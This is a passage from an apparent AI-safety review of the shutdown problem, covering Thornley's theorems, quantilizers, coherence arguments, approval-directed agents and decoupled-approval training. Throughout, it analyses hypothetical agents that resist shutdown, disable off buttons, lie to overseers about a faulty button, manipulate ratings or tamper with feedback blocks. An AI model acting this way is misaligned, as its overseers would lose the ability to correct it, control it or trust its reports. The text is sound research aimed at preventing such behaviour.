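Thornley (2024) doubts that developers could rely on a trained aversion to tampering with a shutdown button, although his own theorem seems to support that approach. *The Shutdown Problem* considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Thornley proves that, under six conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome in which someone presses it.

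Most of the conditions are standard assumptions about rational choice. For example, the agent's preferences aren't circular, it thinks at least one step ahead, and it prefers a higher chance of what it likes better. The unusual condition is that the agent must be indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button. A history is a complete sequence of the agent's actions and the states of its environment.

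The proof works because the agent is indifferent to manipulation itself and cares only about how it changes the odds of the button being pressed. If the agent prefers staying on, preventing the press makes the result it prefers more likely, and it has no reason not to do so. The theorem does not apply to an agent with a penalty for manipulation or a prohibition on it, because that agent is not indifferent.

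In the theorem's basic setting, the agent gives up nothing by manipulating. Thornley proves a further theorem to show that a patient agent will sometimes manipulate even when it has to give something up. He imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts, and which would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. An agent needs at least this much patience to be useful. But the same agent will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown before the second step.

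A trained aversion might also be too narrow. Suppose an agent can block a person's way to the button, and developers reward it for not doing so. Once it stops, it may have learned a general aversion to tampering, or only an aversion to blocking people. In the second case, it could still mislead its operators, threaten them, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. The developers could train against each of these and still produce only a longer list of separate aversions. Thornley argues that nobody understands these systems well enough to tell which kind of aversion an agent has learned.

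Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. An agent resists if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying her. He expects simpler conditions to be easier to instil in agents.

The other danger is that the aversion is too weak. An agent might leave the button alone throughout training and later find an opportunity far more valuable than any it had met before. That opportunity could outweigh the aversion. The finite penalty failed in the same way when the task became worth 1,000, but here nobody knows the size of the penalty.

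Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when Thorstad tells him to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down when asked.

Thorstad replies in part that a request gives the agent information. In the off-button example, the operators ask the agent to shut down. If it complies, the result is worth 0. If it disables the button, the result is worth 9, or −1,000 if the operators have noticed a coming disaster. Even a planner that ranks outcomes will comply if it thinks the chance of disaster is above about 0.9%. But this protects the operators only if the agent trusts their judgement and agrees that the disaster would be bad.

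Thorstad also argues that the request becomes part of the history, so an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will not be indifferent between complying and resisting. Such an agent fails Thornley's unusual condition without any special training about buttons. He argues that developers need to train that particular aversion only if their agents would otherwise cause catastrophes and ignore emphatic requests to stop. He gives his dog as an example of an agent that doesn't always do what he wants but won't seriously harm him.

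Thorstad is right that the theorem alone does not show that future agents will resist such requests. But Thornley wants assurance that they won't, and his doubts also apply to respect for people's wishes, which could be too narrow or too weak. The disagreement is partly about how well training generalises. Thorstad, discussing a different theorem, argues that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. If learned respect for people generalises in this way, it may cover kinds of tampering that nobody thought to train against. Shutdown experiments on language models offer some evidence on this but can't settle how a much more capable agent would behave.

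Thornley's own remedy is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they will not give anything up to delay or hasten shutdown. Such an agent does not need to recognise tampering, but Thorstad objects that it cannot prefer a longer history in which it would do much more good.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that needs no definition of tampering. Her "quantilizer," described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as how often people in the same position would take each action. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth, and with *q* = 1, it imitates people.

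The agent still ranks actions by their expected results, but how ordinary an action is limits how often the agent can choose it. Discarding the worst 90% of actions makes each remaining one at most ten times as likely as before. More generally, if people take action *a* with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability Q(a), which is at most D(a)/q. For any harm c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

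$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from ordinary behaviour. This bound holds even if nobody has written down what counts as harm, which is the main attraction of the design. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same bound achieves a higher expected utility.

Suppose people in the agent's position disable the off button one time in 10,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will disable it at most one time in 1,000, even if disabling it has the highest expected utility. Raising the value of the task from 10 to 1,000 does not change this limit. The agent is also unlikely to write a second program to disable the button, because people rarely do that either. MIRI makes a similar point about an agent that might hand its decisions to an outcome-ranking planner. The quantilizer will avoid doing this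 if it is very unlikely under the ordinary distribution, even though the planner would achieve more.

These limits are for a single choice, and the risk grows when the agent chooses repeatedly.

| Fraction *q* | Highest chance of disabling the button in one choice | Highest chance over 100 independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates people) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 63% |
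| 0.001 | 10% | More than 99.9% |

The risk is greater for plans with several steps. If the agent picks from the best tenth at every step, a harmful sequence of six actions can become up to a million times as likely as it is among people. Picking once from a distribution of complete plans would keep the factor at ten, but then the agent could not choose again as it learned more. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

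The protection a quantilizer offers also depends on the distribution. If people often do something harmful, a quantilizer may do it even more often. The protection can also disappear if all possible outcomes are equally likely under the distribution. When most outcomes require the agent to stay on, most of the best tenth usually will too. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli analyse this kind of quantilizer, along with other decision rules, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

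Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the ordinary behaviour. He gave each agent a flawed reward and measured its performance by a better one. For example, he rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the intended task was to stay up and move forward. The agent that maximised this reward fell over. In a pinball game, the maximising agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely.

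Quantilizers beat the maximising agents by the better measure on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only when *q* was 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited set of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal rule, so the experiment is more a test of the method in practice than of the mathematics.

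Quantilizers also have trouble with tasks at which people almost never succeed. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 performs roughly as well as the best of a hundred ordinary attempts. If only one attempt in a billion would solve a problem, the agent needs a *q* of about a billionth to solve it reliably, and the guarantee then allows up to a billion times the ordinary expected harm.

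## The view that outcome ranking comes back

Approval-directed agents, agents bound by prohibitions, and quantilizers are meant to behave differently from a planner that ranks outcomes. Some researchers doubt that the difference is real, and others doubt that it would last in a very capable system. The simplest reason for doubt is that, whatever an agent does, someone can write down a utility function that its behaviour maximises.

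### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives the recipe. An agent's policy fixes which action it takes after each history *h*. The utility function is then

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An approval-directed agent maximises a utility function that scores it 1 at every step and scores any other policy lower. An agent that never touches its off button also maximises a function of this kind, as does a robot that only twitches. A sceptic can conclude that action-evaluating agents were outcome-ranking planners all along, but with unusual rankings.

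This would matter because of results called coherence arguments. An agent that pays for a circle of swaps, like Byrnes's pizza customer, ends up with what it started with and less money. The theorems show, roughly, that an agent that avoids all such sure losses behaves as if it maximised expected utility. A very intelligent agent would presumably avoid them, so it would look like a maximiser, and many people think maximisers are dangerous. Shah accepts all of this except the last step. He thinks the danger comes from goal-directed behaviour, and the theorems don't establish whether a given maximiser behaves that way.

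Moral philosophers call this kind of redescription "consequentializing". Consequentialists judge acts only by how good their outcomes are, so their view seems to conflict with a rule like "never break a promise". Douglas Portmore described a general way to remove the conflict by counting whatever the rule treats as important about an act as part of its outcome. An outcome that includes the broken promise then ranks lower, so the person who keeps the promise has chosen the better outcome.

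James Dreier argued in 1993 that this works for rules about one's own conduct only if different people can have different rankings. Suppose a red robot and a blue robot are each forbidden to disable their own off button, and the red robot can stop the blue robot from doing so only by disabling its own. The red robot must refrain, so it must rank "only the blue button is disabled" above "only the red button is disabled". If the robots swap places, the blue robot must refrain, which requires the opposite ranking, so no single ranking fits both cases. If the prohibition covers only the action a robot is choosing now, each robot's ranking also has to change from one moment to the next.

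Campbell Brown (2011) thought that a theory with so many rankings should not be called consequentialist. On his definition, everyone must share one ranking. At least one available act must also always be permissible, because at least one always ranks highest. A theory that allows real dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, therefore can't be translated into consequentialist terms.

Whether we describe action-evaluating agents as ranking outcomes matters little for AI safety. The argument that agents will seek resources and preserve themselves depends on the assumption that an action's result excludes the action itself, so that waiting and deceiving an engineer score the same if they have the same result. Redescribing action evaluation as outcome ranking requires dropping that assumption. An agent that counts "I disabled my button" as a terrible outcome still leaves the button alone.

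The redescription also doesn't help predict what the agent will do. An agent that faces 100 yes-or-no choices can behave in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and each of them maximises some function of Shah's kind, so knowing that the agent maximises such a function rules out none of them.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses a connection, because people call a system goal-directed when treating it as a maximiser helps predict it. "It wants to win" predicts thousands of a chess robot's moves in four words, while Shah's function is as long as a list of everything the agent does. This is a fair test of goal-directedness, and it distinguishes designs that the redescription treats as the same. The shortest good description of an agent with a prohibition has to mention what it won't do as well as what it is trying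 to achieve.

### Counting outcomes and counting histories

Alexander Turner's results from 2021 make the difference exact. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on can lead to any of three others, depending on what the agent does next. If the agent's ranking of the four outcomes is random, each is equally likely to come first, so the agent prefers to stay on with probability 3/4. It doesn't need to value survival to have this preference, because staying on gives it access to more of the outcomes it might rank first.

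Now suppose the agent ranks its own sequences of actions as well as their outcomes. After shutdown, it can still send any of three signals to motors that no longer respond, so each branch contains three histories. The agent's favourite history is then equally likely to be in either branch, and the figure falls to 1/2.

Turner's example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. Flipping the first pixel on the first move "kills" the agent, meaning its later moves have no effect on the image. With four pixels and ten moves, dying leaves one possible sequence of images, while flipping the second pixel leaves 4⁹, or 262,144. An agent with a random ranking of image sequences would almost always prefer to flip the second pixel. But each of these first moves leaves 262,144 possible action sequences, and swapping the two branches turns any ranking of action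 sequences that favours living into one that favours dying.

| What the agent ranks | Tendency to keep its options open |
|---|---|
| Sequences of observations | Strong |
| States of the world | Moderate |
| Sequences of actions and observations | None |

The order of the rows shows that caring about the whole course of events is not enough to make an agent safe. An agent that ranks whole sequences of observations has a stronger tendency to stay on than one that ranks states, because there are many more sequences than states. The tendency disappears only when the agent's own actions count separately. Even then, it can return if the agent cares about results in the ordinary way. In the first example, if the agent gives the three histories after shutdown the same value because it gets nothing done in any of them, they count as one outcome and the figure returns to 3/4.

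A probability of 1/2 is also no reason to trust an agent. It means you can't predict whether an agent will resist shutdown just from knowing that it ranks action histories. Turner notes that the best policy for a random ranking of this kind tends to look like random twitching, so a useful agent's ranking is not a random draw. One reader of Shah's essay suggested that the simplest utility functions might mostly be power-seeking ones even if the average one isn't, which would matter if training favours simple functions. Turner later warned against treating the reward used in training as the goal that the trained agent pursues.

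Yudkowsky objected that Shah had answered an argument nobody was making. He said an agent could in principle prefer histories full of circular trades, but almost any training that grades later results would penalize strategies that produce them, so the preference would not survive. Byrnes replied that the argument has to show both that an agent will care about outcomes and that an agent that cares about outcomes will seek power. He agreed that training may well give a reason to expect agents to care about outcomes, but said that coherence can't. Grace (2021) takes a middle position in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that coherence gives agents and their designers reasons to move towards goal-directedness but doesn't guarantee that they get there.

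Redescription therefore does not prove that action-evaluating agents are planners. The more practical worry remains that something in the agent, or in the process that made it, selects for results.

### Goals inside the predictor

Outcome ranking could return in an approval-directed agent through the part that predicts approval. Arthur needs accurate forecasts of Hugh's ratings. Suppose its predictor has an average error of 0.05 and could cut this to 0.01 by taking over a neighbour's idle servers. If the predictor chooses its internal steps by how much they improve accuracy, it will take the servers. It will also seek more data about Hugh, and it has a reason to avoid being switched off halfway through a forecast. Arthur would still choose its outward actions by approval, but the predictor would be a planner with accuracy as its goal.

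IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several statements of a related worry, that the predictor may itself contain goal-directed parts. Hugh is a person with goals, so predicting him in detail may require a model that reasons about how to achieve goals. If the model is detailed enough, the simulated reasoner might try to influence the world outside the simulation. In the long run, goal-directed parts could overpower the approval-directed layer around them.

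The second worry needs an extra step, because modelling a goal is different from having it. Byrnes illustrates this in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), while discussing a different problem. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns what he wants and what queuing will get him, but that knowledge alone doesn't make the observer want to join the queue. Hunters work out what their prey is thinking without wanting it to escape. So a predictor can represent Hugh's aims as facts about Hugh. The worry applies only if something in the simulation can choose its outputs for their effect outside it. But Byrnes's point also raises a problem for approval-directed agents, since a system can predict exactly what Hugh would approve of without caring whether he approves.

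Christiano anticipated the first worry in his 2014 essay and answered that Arthur's internal decisions could also be approval-directed. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly, and the expected gain in accuracy would count only as far as Hugh cared about it. Hugh presumably wouldn't approve of taking the neighbour's servers. Christiano argued that if Hugh's judgements are coherent, a series of steps he approves of should produce behaviour he approves of, just as a series of steps that each maximise some quantity maximises it overall.

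He thought this might even be better than maximising Hugh's approval from the outside, because an internally approval-directed agent would not search for actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. This partly answers Carey's worry about wide searches, but it relies instead on Hugh's ratings of thousands of small mental steps.

In his own programming, Christiano needed a function to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, and he was using a mediocre rule of thumb. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label, or to ask for more examples when it was unsure. He admitted that this approach may be harder in general, because there is much more data about what leads to what than about what a user approves of.

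The approach can't govern every step of a computation. Working out whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one part of memory to another requires moving other numbers, and each of those moves would need its own approval. Christiano conceded this regress and said that, at the lowest level, a program carries out an instruction because that instruction comes next. He added that the same is true of goal-directed systems. A chess program copies a number because it is following an instruction the programmer chose or a rule of thumb a learning process produced, not because it has calculated that copying the number will help it win.

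That does stop the regress, but how safe it is depends on the computation that goes unchecked. Suppose that one approval check takes 10,000 operations and that Arthur makes one for every million operations of thinking. The checks then add only 1% to the computation, but Arthur runs each block of a million operations without predicting Hugh's opinion of the steps inside it. A block of fixed arithmetic written by a programmer is little cause for worry, because it has no way to acquire servers. But if developers trained the block to make accurate predictions, they selected it for its results, and a million operations may be enough for some planning. Christiano's comparison with goal-directed systems shows that the regress isn't unique to his design, but not that the unapproved parts are harmless.

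One of the sceptics whom IssaRice quotes makes a similar complaint about the agent as a whole, which is that taking the action with the highest predicted approval is still picking the highest score. If the agent avoids hard searching because Hugh disapproves of it, the sceptic wants someone to write down the mathematics of what it does instead, and until then the same problems may return. It is reasonable to want a specification, but the sceptic gives no argument that every specification must fail. The bottom layer also has to be capable of something like planning before it is dangerous, so it matters how much planning hard tasks require.

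### Whether hard tasks require steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that an AI able to achieve hard things must steer towards outcomes. A system developing a new kind of medicine, for example, will meet unforeseen obstacles. Each time, it must notice that its last step didn't bring the medicine any closer and find one that does. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't identify which of the remaining actions would work. They conclude that a capable agent must contain something that ranks actions by their results, whatever its designers call it, and that this part has the usual reasons to acquire resources and keep running.

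Shah has offered Google Maps as a counterexample. It finds good plans, which a person then carries out, and it does not try to stay switched on. Another researcher replied that Google Maps works entirely within a map that people gave it, whereas a system able to solve open-ended problems has to build its own picture of the world, which would include the fact that resources are useful. The researcher added that if the system's plans were also too complicated for a person to understand, the person carrying them out would only be doing what the machine chose.

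Byrnes accepts much of the competence argument, which is why he gave his paperclip AI a long-term goal as well as a concern for human control. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he strongly expects superintelligent AI to have some preferences about the future, but he thinks it could also have other kinds of preferences.

He is nevertheless pessimistic about what happens by default. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he asks readers to imagine closing a box of AI systems and opening it much later to find as much new knowledge as human civilisation has produced over centuries. He thinks any detailed account of such a box will include ruthless outcome-seeking agents, either put in at the start or created by the process inside. In his view, whatever the systems had picked up from human writing would fade over subjective centuries, and selection for what works would replace it. The thought experiment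 is persuasive about selection, since ideas that don't work do get dropped. It is less persuasive about ruthlessness, because human civilisation is the one known box of this kind and it contains many people who care about how they behave.

In one version of the competence argument, purely outcome-seeking AIs will outcompete mixed ones. Byrnes replies that an AI can care about other things and still be outcome-seeking enough to take control first. His example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who, like everyone else, cared about more than distant results. Byrnes is confident that an AI equivalent to a million sped-up copies of von Neumann could stop any rival from being built. This reply depends on his expectation that a single AI will come to dominate the world, so it doesn't help someone who expects many competing systems, and it offers little comfort even to those who agree with him.

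Byrnes gave a smaller example, a classroom stock market in which the pupils don't care about ending with the most play money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. They would leave easy profits untaken. Another commenter answered that those pupils would soon run out of play money, and that the few who traded sensibly would then set the prices. Both are right. Pupils could have such preferences, but those pupils would lose influence if money buys influence and someone else wants the money. Whether mixed agents would survive therefore depends on who else is in the market and on the rules people set for it.

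*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* argues that buyers and AI labs will prefer agents with firm rules and limited powers, for the same reason that employers don't want subordinates who decide for themselves when to break a rule. At roughly human ability, an agent that cares only about the quality of its code need not be a worse programmer than one that cares about the whole future. According to the essay, however, the pressure from buyers and labs weakens as systems approach superintelligence.

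The argument's strength therefore depends on how much capability people need. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that developers don't need AI systems with long-term goals that would remain safe under extreme optimisation. It relies mainly on systems of intermediate ability that can help with safety research. Ngo expressed a similar hope in his published debate with Yudkowsky, saying that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looks very difficult for humans, but that at some point AI systems will be doing most of the work. This plan aims to avoid the hardest case but doesn't refute the claim that it exists.

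Today's language models can do difficult work and mostly don't behave like ruthless planners. Byrnes thinks this is weak evidence about later systems because today's models get most of their ability from imitating human text. In his partly made-up example, a model's chance of producing a hard proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after it has learned to predict human text, and 30% after all further training. Imitation then accounts for a factor of 10⁴⁷ and the later rewards for a factor of 300. He wrote in 2025 that people should worry more if rewards for success come to supply much more of the ability.

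An agent with mixed preferences also isn't safe just because they are mixed. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, a discussion in which Byrnes took part, includes the point that caring about the future at all gives an agent reasons to seek power unless its other concerns override them. Whether it seeks power then depends on how strong those other concerns are by comparison. Thorstad calls it "rapid swamping" when an agent could achieve so much of some goal that this outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. He thinks nobody has shown that agents will be misaligned to that degree. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but no one expects it to take over the world. He is right that a small error in values doesn't establish swamping, but in a system capable enough to achieve enormous amounts of what it wants, even a modest weight on results could cause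 it.

### What Yudkowsky's position is

Byrnes presented his argument as a disagreement with Yudkowsky, whom he read as expecting superintelligent AI to behave like a pure consequentialist by default. Readers told him that he had misread Yudkowsky. One pointed out that Yudkowsky usually states what an agent cares about before applying a coherence argument to it. Yudkowsky had even allowed that an agent may value a comfortable feeling of certainty while it decides, and objected only that this would be a strange thing to value most when lives were at stake. A second reader said that Yudkowsky meant utility functions to cover whole trajectories of the world, not only its distant future.

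Byrnes wasn't convinced, but he added a note to the essay telling readers who think he misread Yudkowsky to take his question as "Why might someone expect pure consequentialism?" He strongly expected Yudkowsky to agree, if asked directly, that utility maximisation alone implies nothing about behaviour. He guessed, with low confidence, that Yudkowsky hadn't applied this to the rest of his thinking.

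If the readers are right, the two men disagree less than it seemed, and about something else. Everyone agrees that preferences about what happens along the way are possible. The second reader's challenge was to write one down, including exactly how it trades off against results. He expected that anyone who tried would find the function complicated, and that training would therefore be unlikely to produce it. Byrnes agreed that he hadn't written one.

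Such a function is easy to write for the off-button example. It takes the value of the results and subtracts a penalty if the agent disables the button. The difficulty is defining "disables", which has to cover decoy buttons, misled operators and second programs. This makes the challenge serious, but the same difficulty applies to outcomes. "Plenty of medicine" and "a good future" are also short phrases for complicated concepts, and a system that learned human concepts well enough to pursue those outcomes might also learn what counts as disabling the button.

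### Would a mixed agent keep its restraint?

Even if developers built an agent with the right mixture, it might not stay that way. A reader of Shah's essay conjectured that if part of an agent is goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the rest. Shah thought this plausible but said that proving it would require some assumption about the rest of the agent.

The conjecture looks right for at least one design. Suppose an agent uses one utility function while it works and switches to another, which favours obedience, when its operators ask it to stop. While the first function is in charge, the agent will get more done if the second never takes over, so it has a reason to remove the switch. Combining the two into a single function avoids this problem because there is no longer a second function to take over. But the combined function has to assign a value to obedience, which brings back the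 finite penalty and its limits.

Byrnes thinks the general claim is probably wrong, or at least overstated. He says the agent itself does all the optimising, by methods it wants to use, though people sometimes describe "optimization pressure" as a force acting on it from outside. He also objects when people picture restraint as a rule that the agent follows grudgingly while it looks for loopholes, since someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all their intelligence to be one.

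A commenter answered that enthusiasm doesn't remove loopholes. An agent with several aims will look for clever ways to satisfy them all, and it will see a good solution where its designers see a loophole. The commenter also argued that an AI that wants more people to live has a reason to build successors that want this too, while an AI that merely objects to committing murder itself does not, because its successors' murders would not be its own. He compared this objection to disgust at picking up insects. A person who feels it may be happy to let someone else pick them up, and might get rid of the feeling if it became a nuisance.

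Byrnes answered by proposing a preference for a lasting feature of the world, like his paperclip AI's concern that humans remain in control. An AI that wants its user to keep power continuously would want its successors to have the same preference. The commenter agreed that such a preference would be stable but said he would still call it consequentialist. Byrnes also suggested that the ordinary idea of responsibility might extend a personal rule to successors, just as someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has been a bad friend.

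The exchange exposes a tradeoff between two designs for off buttons. A rule that covers only the action the agent is choosing now stops it from disabling one button to save two. But the agent can delete that rule today and disable the button tomorrow, because neither step breaks the rule at the time. In the original example, that plan is worth about 9, while leaving everything alone is worth 7. An agent that wants as few disabled buttons as possible would reject that plan, but it would disable one button to save two.

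| What the agent avoids | Would it delete its own restraint? | Would it disable one button to save two? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling a button now | Yes | No |
| Any button being disabled, by anyone | No | Yes |
| Disabling a button now, removing this restraint, or building an agent without it | No | No |

The third row shows that reflection need not destroy an agent's restraint. When an agent edits itself or builds a successor, it is taking an action, so a rule about actions can cover it. The same answer applies to Omohundro's system that builds proxies, and it has the same weakness, because the agent must recognise every way of removing the restraint.

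Some of those ways involve no decision by the agent. Byrnes expects advanced AI to keep learning while it works, inventing new options and new ways of thinking about its surroundings. He writes that an agent with good intentions at one moment "becomes a different AGI as you run it". Over months of such learning, its idea of what counts as disabling a button could shift. A rule against removing the restraint would not prevent this, because the agent would not have chosen to remove anything.

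## Does seeking approval give an agent reason to influence its overseer?

An approval-directed agent doesn't need its own definition of disabling a button, because it can go by what its overseer would think. But the agent may be able to change the overseer's opinion. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whose approval it seeks and when that person gives it.

Suppose the agent in the off-button example can also falsely convince the overseer that the button is faulty and could start a fire, and then disable it. Present approval is the rating the overseer, as he is now, would give a proposed action if he considered it. He would rate this whole plan 0.02, a little below disabling the button openly, because it adds a lie. Eventual approval is the rating he will actually record later, after the agent's action may have changed him or what he sees. Once the lie has worked, he will record 0.95,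 because he will be glad that the supposedly dangerous button is gone and the task is done.

| Action | Present approval | Eventual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Disable it openly | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mislead the overseer, then disable it | 0.02 | 0.95 |

An agent that seeks present approval leaves the button alone, while one that seeks eventual approval tells the lie because doing so leads to eventual approval of 0.95 rather than 0.90. Both agents understand the plan equally well and know that the overseer would object to it now.

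Monitoring deters an agent that seeks eventual approval only if it catches lies often enough. If the overseer would record 1 when the lie works and 0 when he discovers it, an expected rating of 0.95 means the agent sees a 5% chance of discovery. The agent will give up the lie only when that chance exceeds 10%, and a more capable liar can keep it lower. The chance of discovery doesn't affect present approval, because the overseer already knows about the lie when he rates the plan.

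Hugh's present approval depends on how much of the plan he considers. If he hears only that the agent wants to disconnect a faulty button, he might rate the plan 0.95 today. Christiano defines approval by what Hugh would say if he understood the situation. In principle, this rules out approval based on a partial description, but someone still has to make sure that the rating reflects such an understanding.

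### Judging plans by the current overseer

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explained the reasoning behind present approval in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). He began with agents that predict their future reward and choose whatever raises it. Such an agent can increase its reward by hacking the system that supplies it, a failure researchers call wireheading.

Suppose Omohundro's chess robot can either win 100 games or rewrite its utility function to output a million and win none. A robot that predicts the function's future output will prefer the rewrite, by 1,000,000 to 100. A robot that judges both plans with its current function will prefer to play chess, by 100 to 0, because that function counts games won. Judging plans this way solves what Demski called the easy problem of wireheading.

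The hard problem arises when the utility function refers to a person, for example by measuring how much they like the plan. The agent then has no reason to edit the function but may have a reason to manipulate the person. Approval-directed agents use the earlier solution, except that the current human judges plans instead of the current utility function. The current overseer, who has not been brainwashed, gives a low rating to a plan to brainwash them.

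The analogy is a good reason to seek present approval, but the two cases differ in practice. The robot's utility function is code that it can run as often as needed, but the overseer is a person with limited time. Byrnes points out in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* that a person going about his day considers several plans a second, and that useful AI work would probably require billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be expressed in the AI's own concepts, which a person may not understand. So the agent needs a learned model to stand in for the overseer, and Demski left open how far anyone could trust it.

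One danger is that the stand-in learns the wrong thing from correct examples. Demski imagines teaching a system to build bridges by showing it cases of bridge-building and cases of other activities. If it judges success by what its camera shows, it can play itself a video of a bridge. Its designers could instead have it judge by its model of the physical world, in which a video is not a bridge. But the rule "a bridge is whatever people labelled as a bridge in the training data" fits that data at least as well as the intended rule. People cannot provide a counterexample, because they would have to label the same case as both a bridge and not a bridge.

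Approval has the same ambiguity. It could mean what Hugh thinks of the action or the number recorded for it. The two agree on every training example, but only the second gives the agent a reason to interfere with the record. Demski tentatively suggested resolving the ambiguity by asking people about imaginary cases, including worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. For approval, one such case might be an action that appals Hugh but that a hacked terminal records as a 1. This remedy requires the agent to explain its concepts in terms that people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

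### When the agent's choice affects the ratings

The version of Arthur that learns from examples faces this ambiguity, though Christiano had argued that it would not try to manipulate Hugh's ratings. A reader objected that if some message could hack Hugh's mind and make him approve of everything, Arthur would surely send it.

Christiano answered with an example in which action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If his usual ratings are 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y, an agent that maximizes the rating it receives will choose X and get 0.7 instead of 0.6. Arthur compares how Hugh would rate the two actions, so it will choose Y, which Hugh rates higher whether or not X has inflated his ratings. For this to work, Hugh must also rate actions that Arthur did not take.

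Arthur has less protection when manipulation reverses the order of the ratings. In the off-button example, an overseer who believes the lie about the fire might rate leaving the button alone at only 0.10, since it now looks negligent. Let *h* be the probability, in the agent's own estimate, that it will tell the lie. Its predicted ratings are then

$$\text{leave alone: } 0.90(1-h)+0.10h \qquad \text{lie: } 0.02(1-h)+0.95h$$

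If the agent thinks it has a 10% chance of lying, it predicts 0.82 for leaving the button alone and about 0.11 for lying, so it stays honest. If it thinks the chance is 90%, it predicts 0.18 and about 0.86, so it lies. The two predictions are equal when the chance, *h*, is about 0.51. Above that, expecting to lie gives the agent a reason to lie, and it does.

Christiano accepted that such a belief could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that an outsider who displaced Hugh could exploit it by approving of the actions that displaced him. He relied more on two other safeguards: making each action too small to contain a whole attack, and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened, which amounts to present approval.

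### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turn this reasoning into a training method. They first describe an impractical version in which the agent sends a person a description of each action and waits for a rating before acting, so an act of tampering can't improve its own rating.

Their method gets a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and submits the other to the overseer as a query. Training then makes the queried action more or less likely according to its rating, and does not use the action the agent carried out. Training is also myopic, meaning each rating affects only the action it is about. The overseer is supposed to have already considered long-term consequences when rating the action.

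Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 0.90, or tamper, which deserves 0.02 but adds 1 to the next rating. In ordinary training, work receives 0.90 and tampering receives 1.02, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent takes each action half the time, and the overseer rates an action queried separately from the one taken. Queries about work receive 0.90 half the time and 1.90 the other half, an average of 1.40. Queries about tampering average 0.52. Tampering raises both averages by 0.50, so work still rates 0.88 higher.

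For agents that choose actions at random according to a policy π, Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

Here δ(s, k) is the true rating of the queried action *k* in situation *s*, *c* is the amount that tampering adds, and the gradient ∇ log π gives the direction in which training adjusts the network to make *k* more likely. The term with *c* averages to zero because *c* doesn't depend on *k* and the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1.

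The team tested the method in a simulated room where an agent collects apples. Each small apple is worth 1. A large one is worth 10 and ends the episode, and it sits behind a door that the agent can unlock. The simulation stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training with policy gradients, except the standard rewards | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
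|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The decoupled agent disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, the same rate as a comparison agent whose rewards did not pass through the blocks and which had nothing to gain from disturbing them. With another learning algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Much of the improvement over standard training came from myopic approval rather than decoupling. Agents with ordinary approval threw a block if they came across one on the way to an apple, but did not go looking for blocks.

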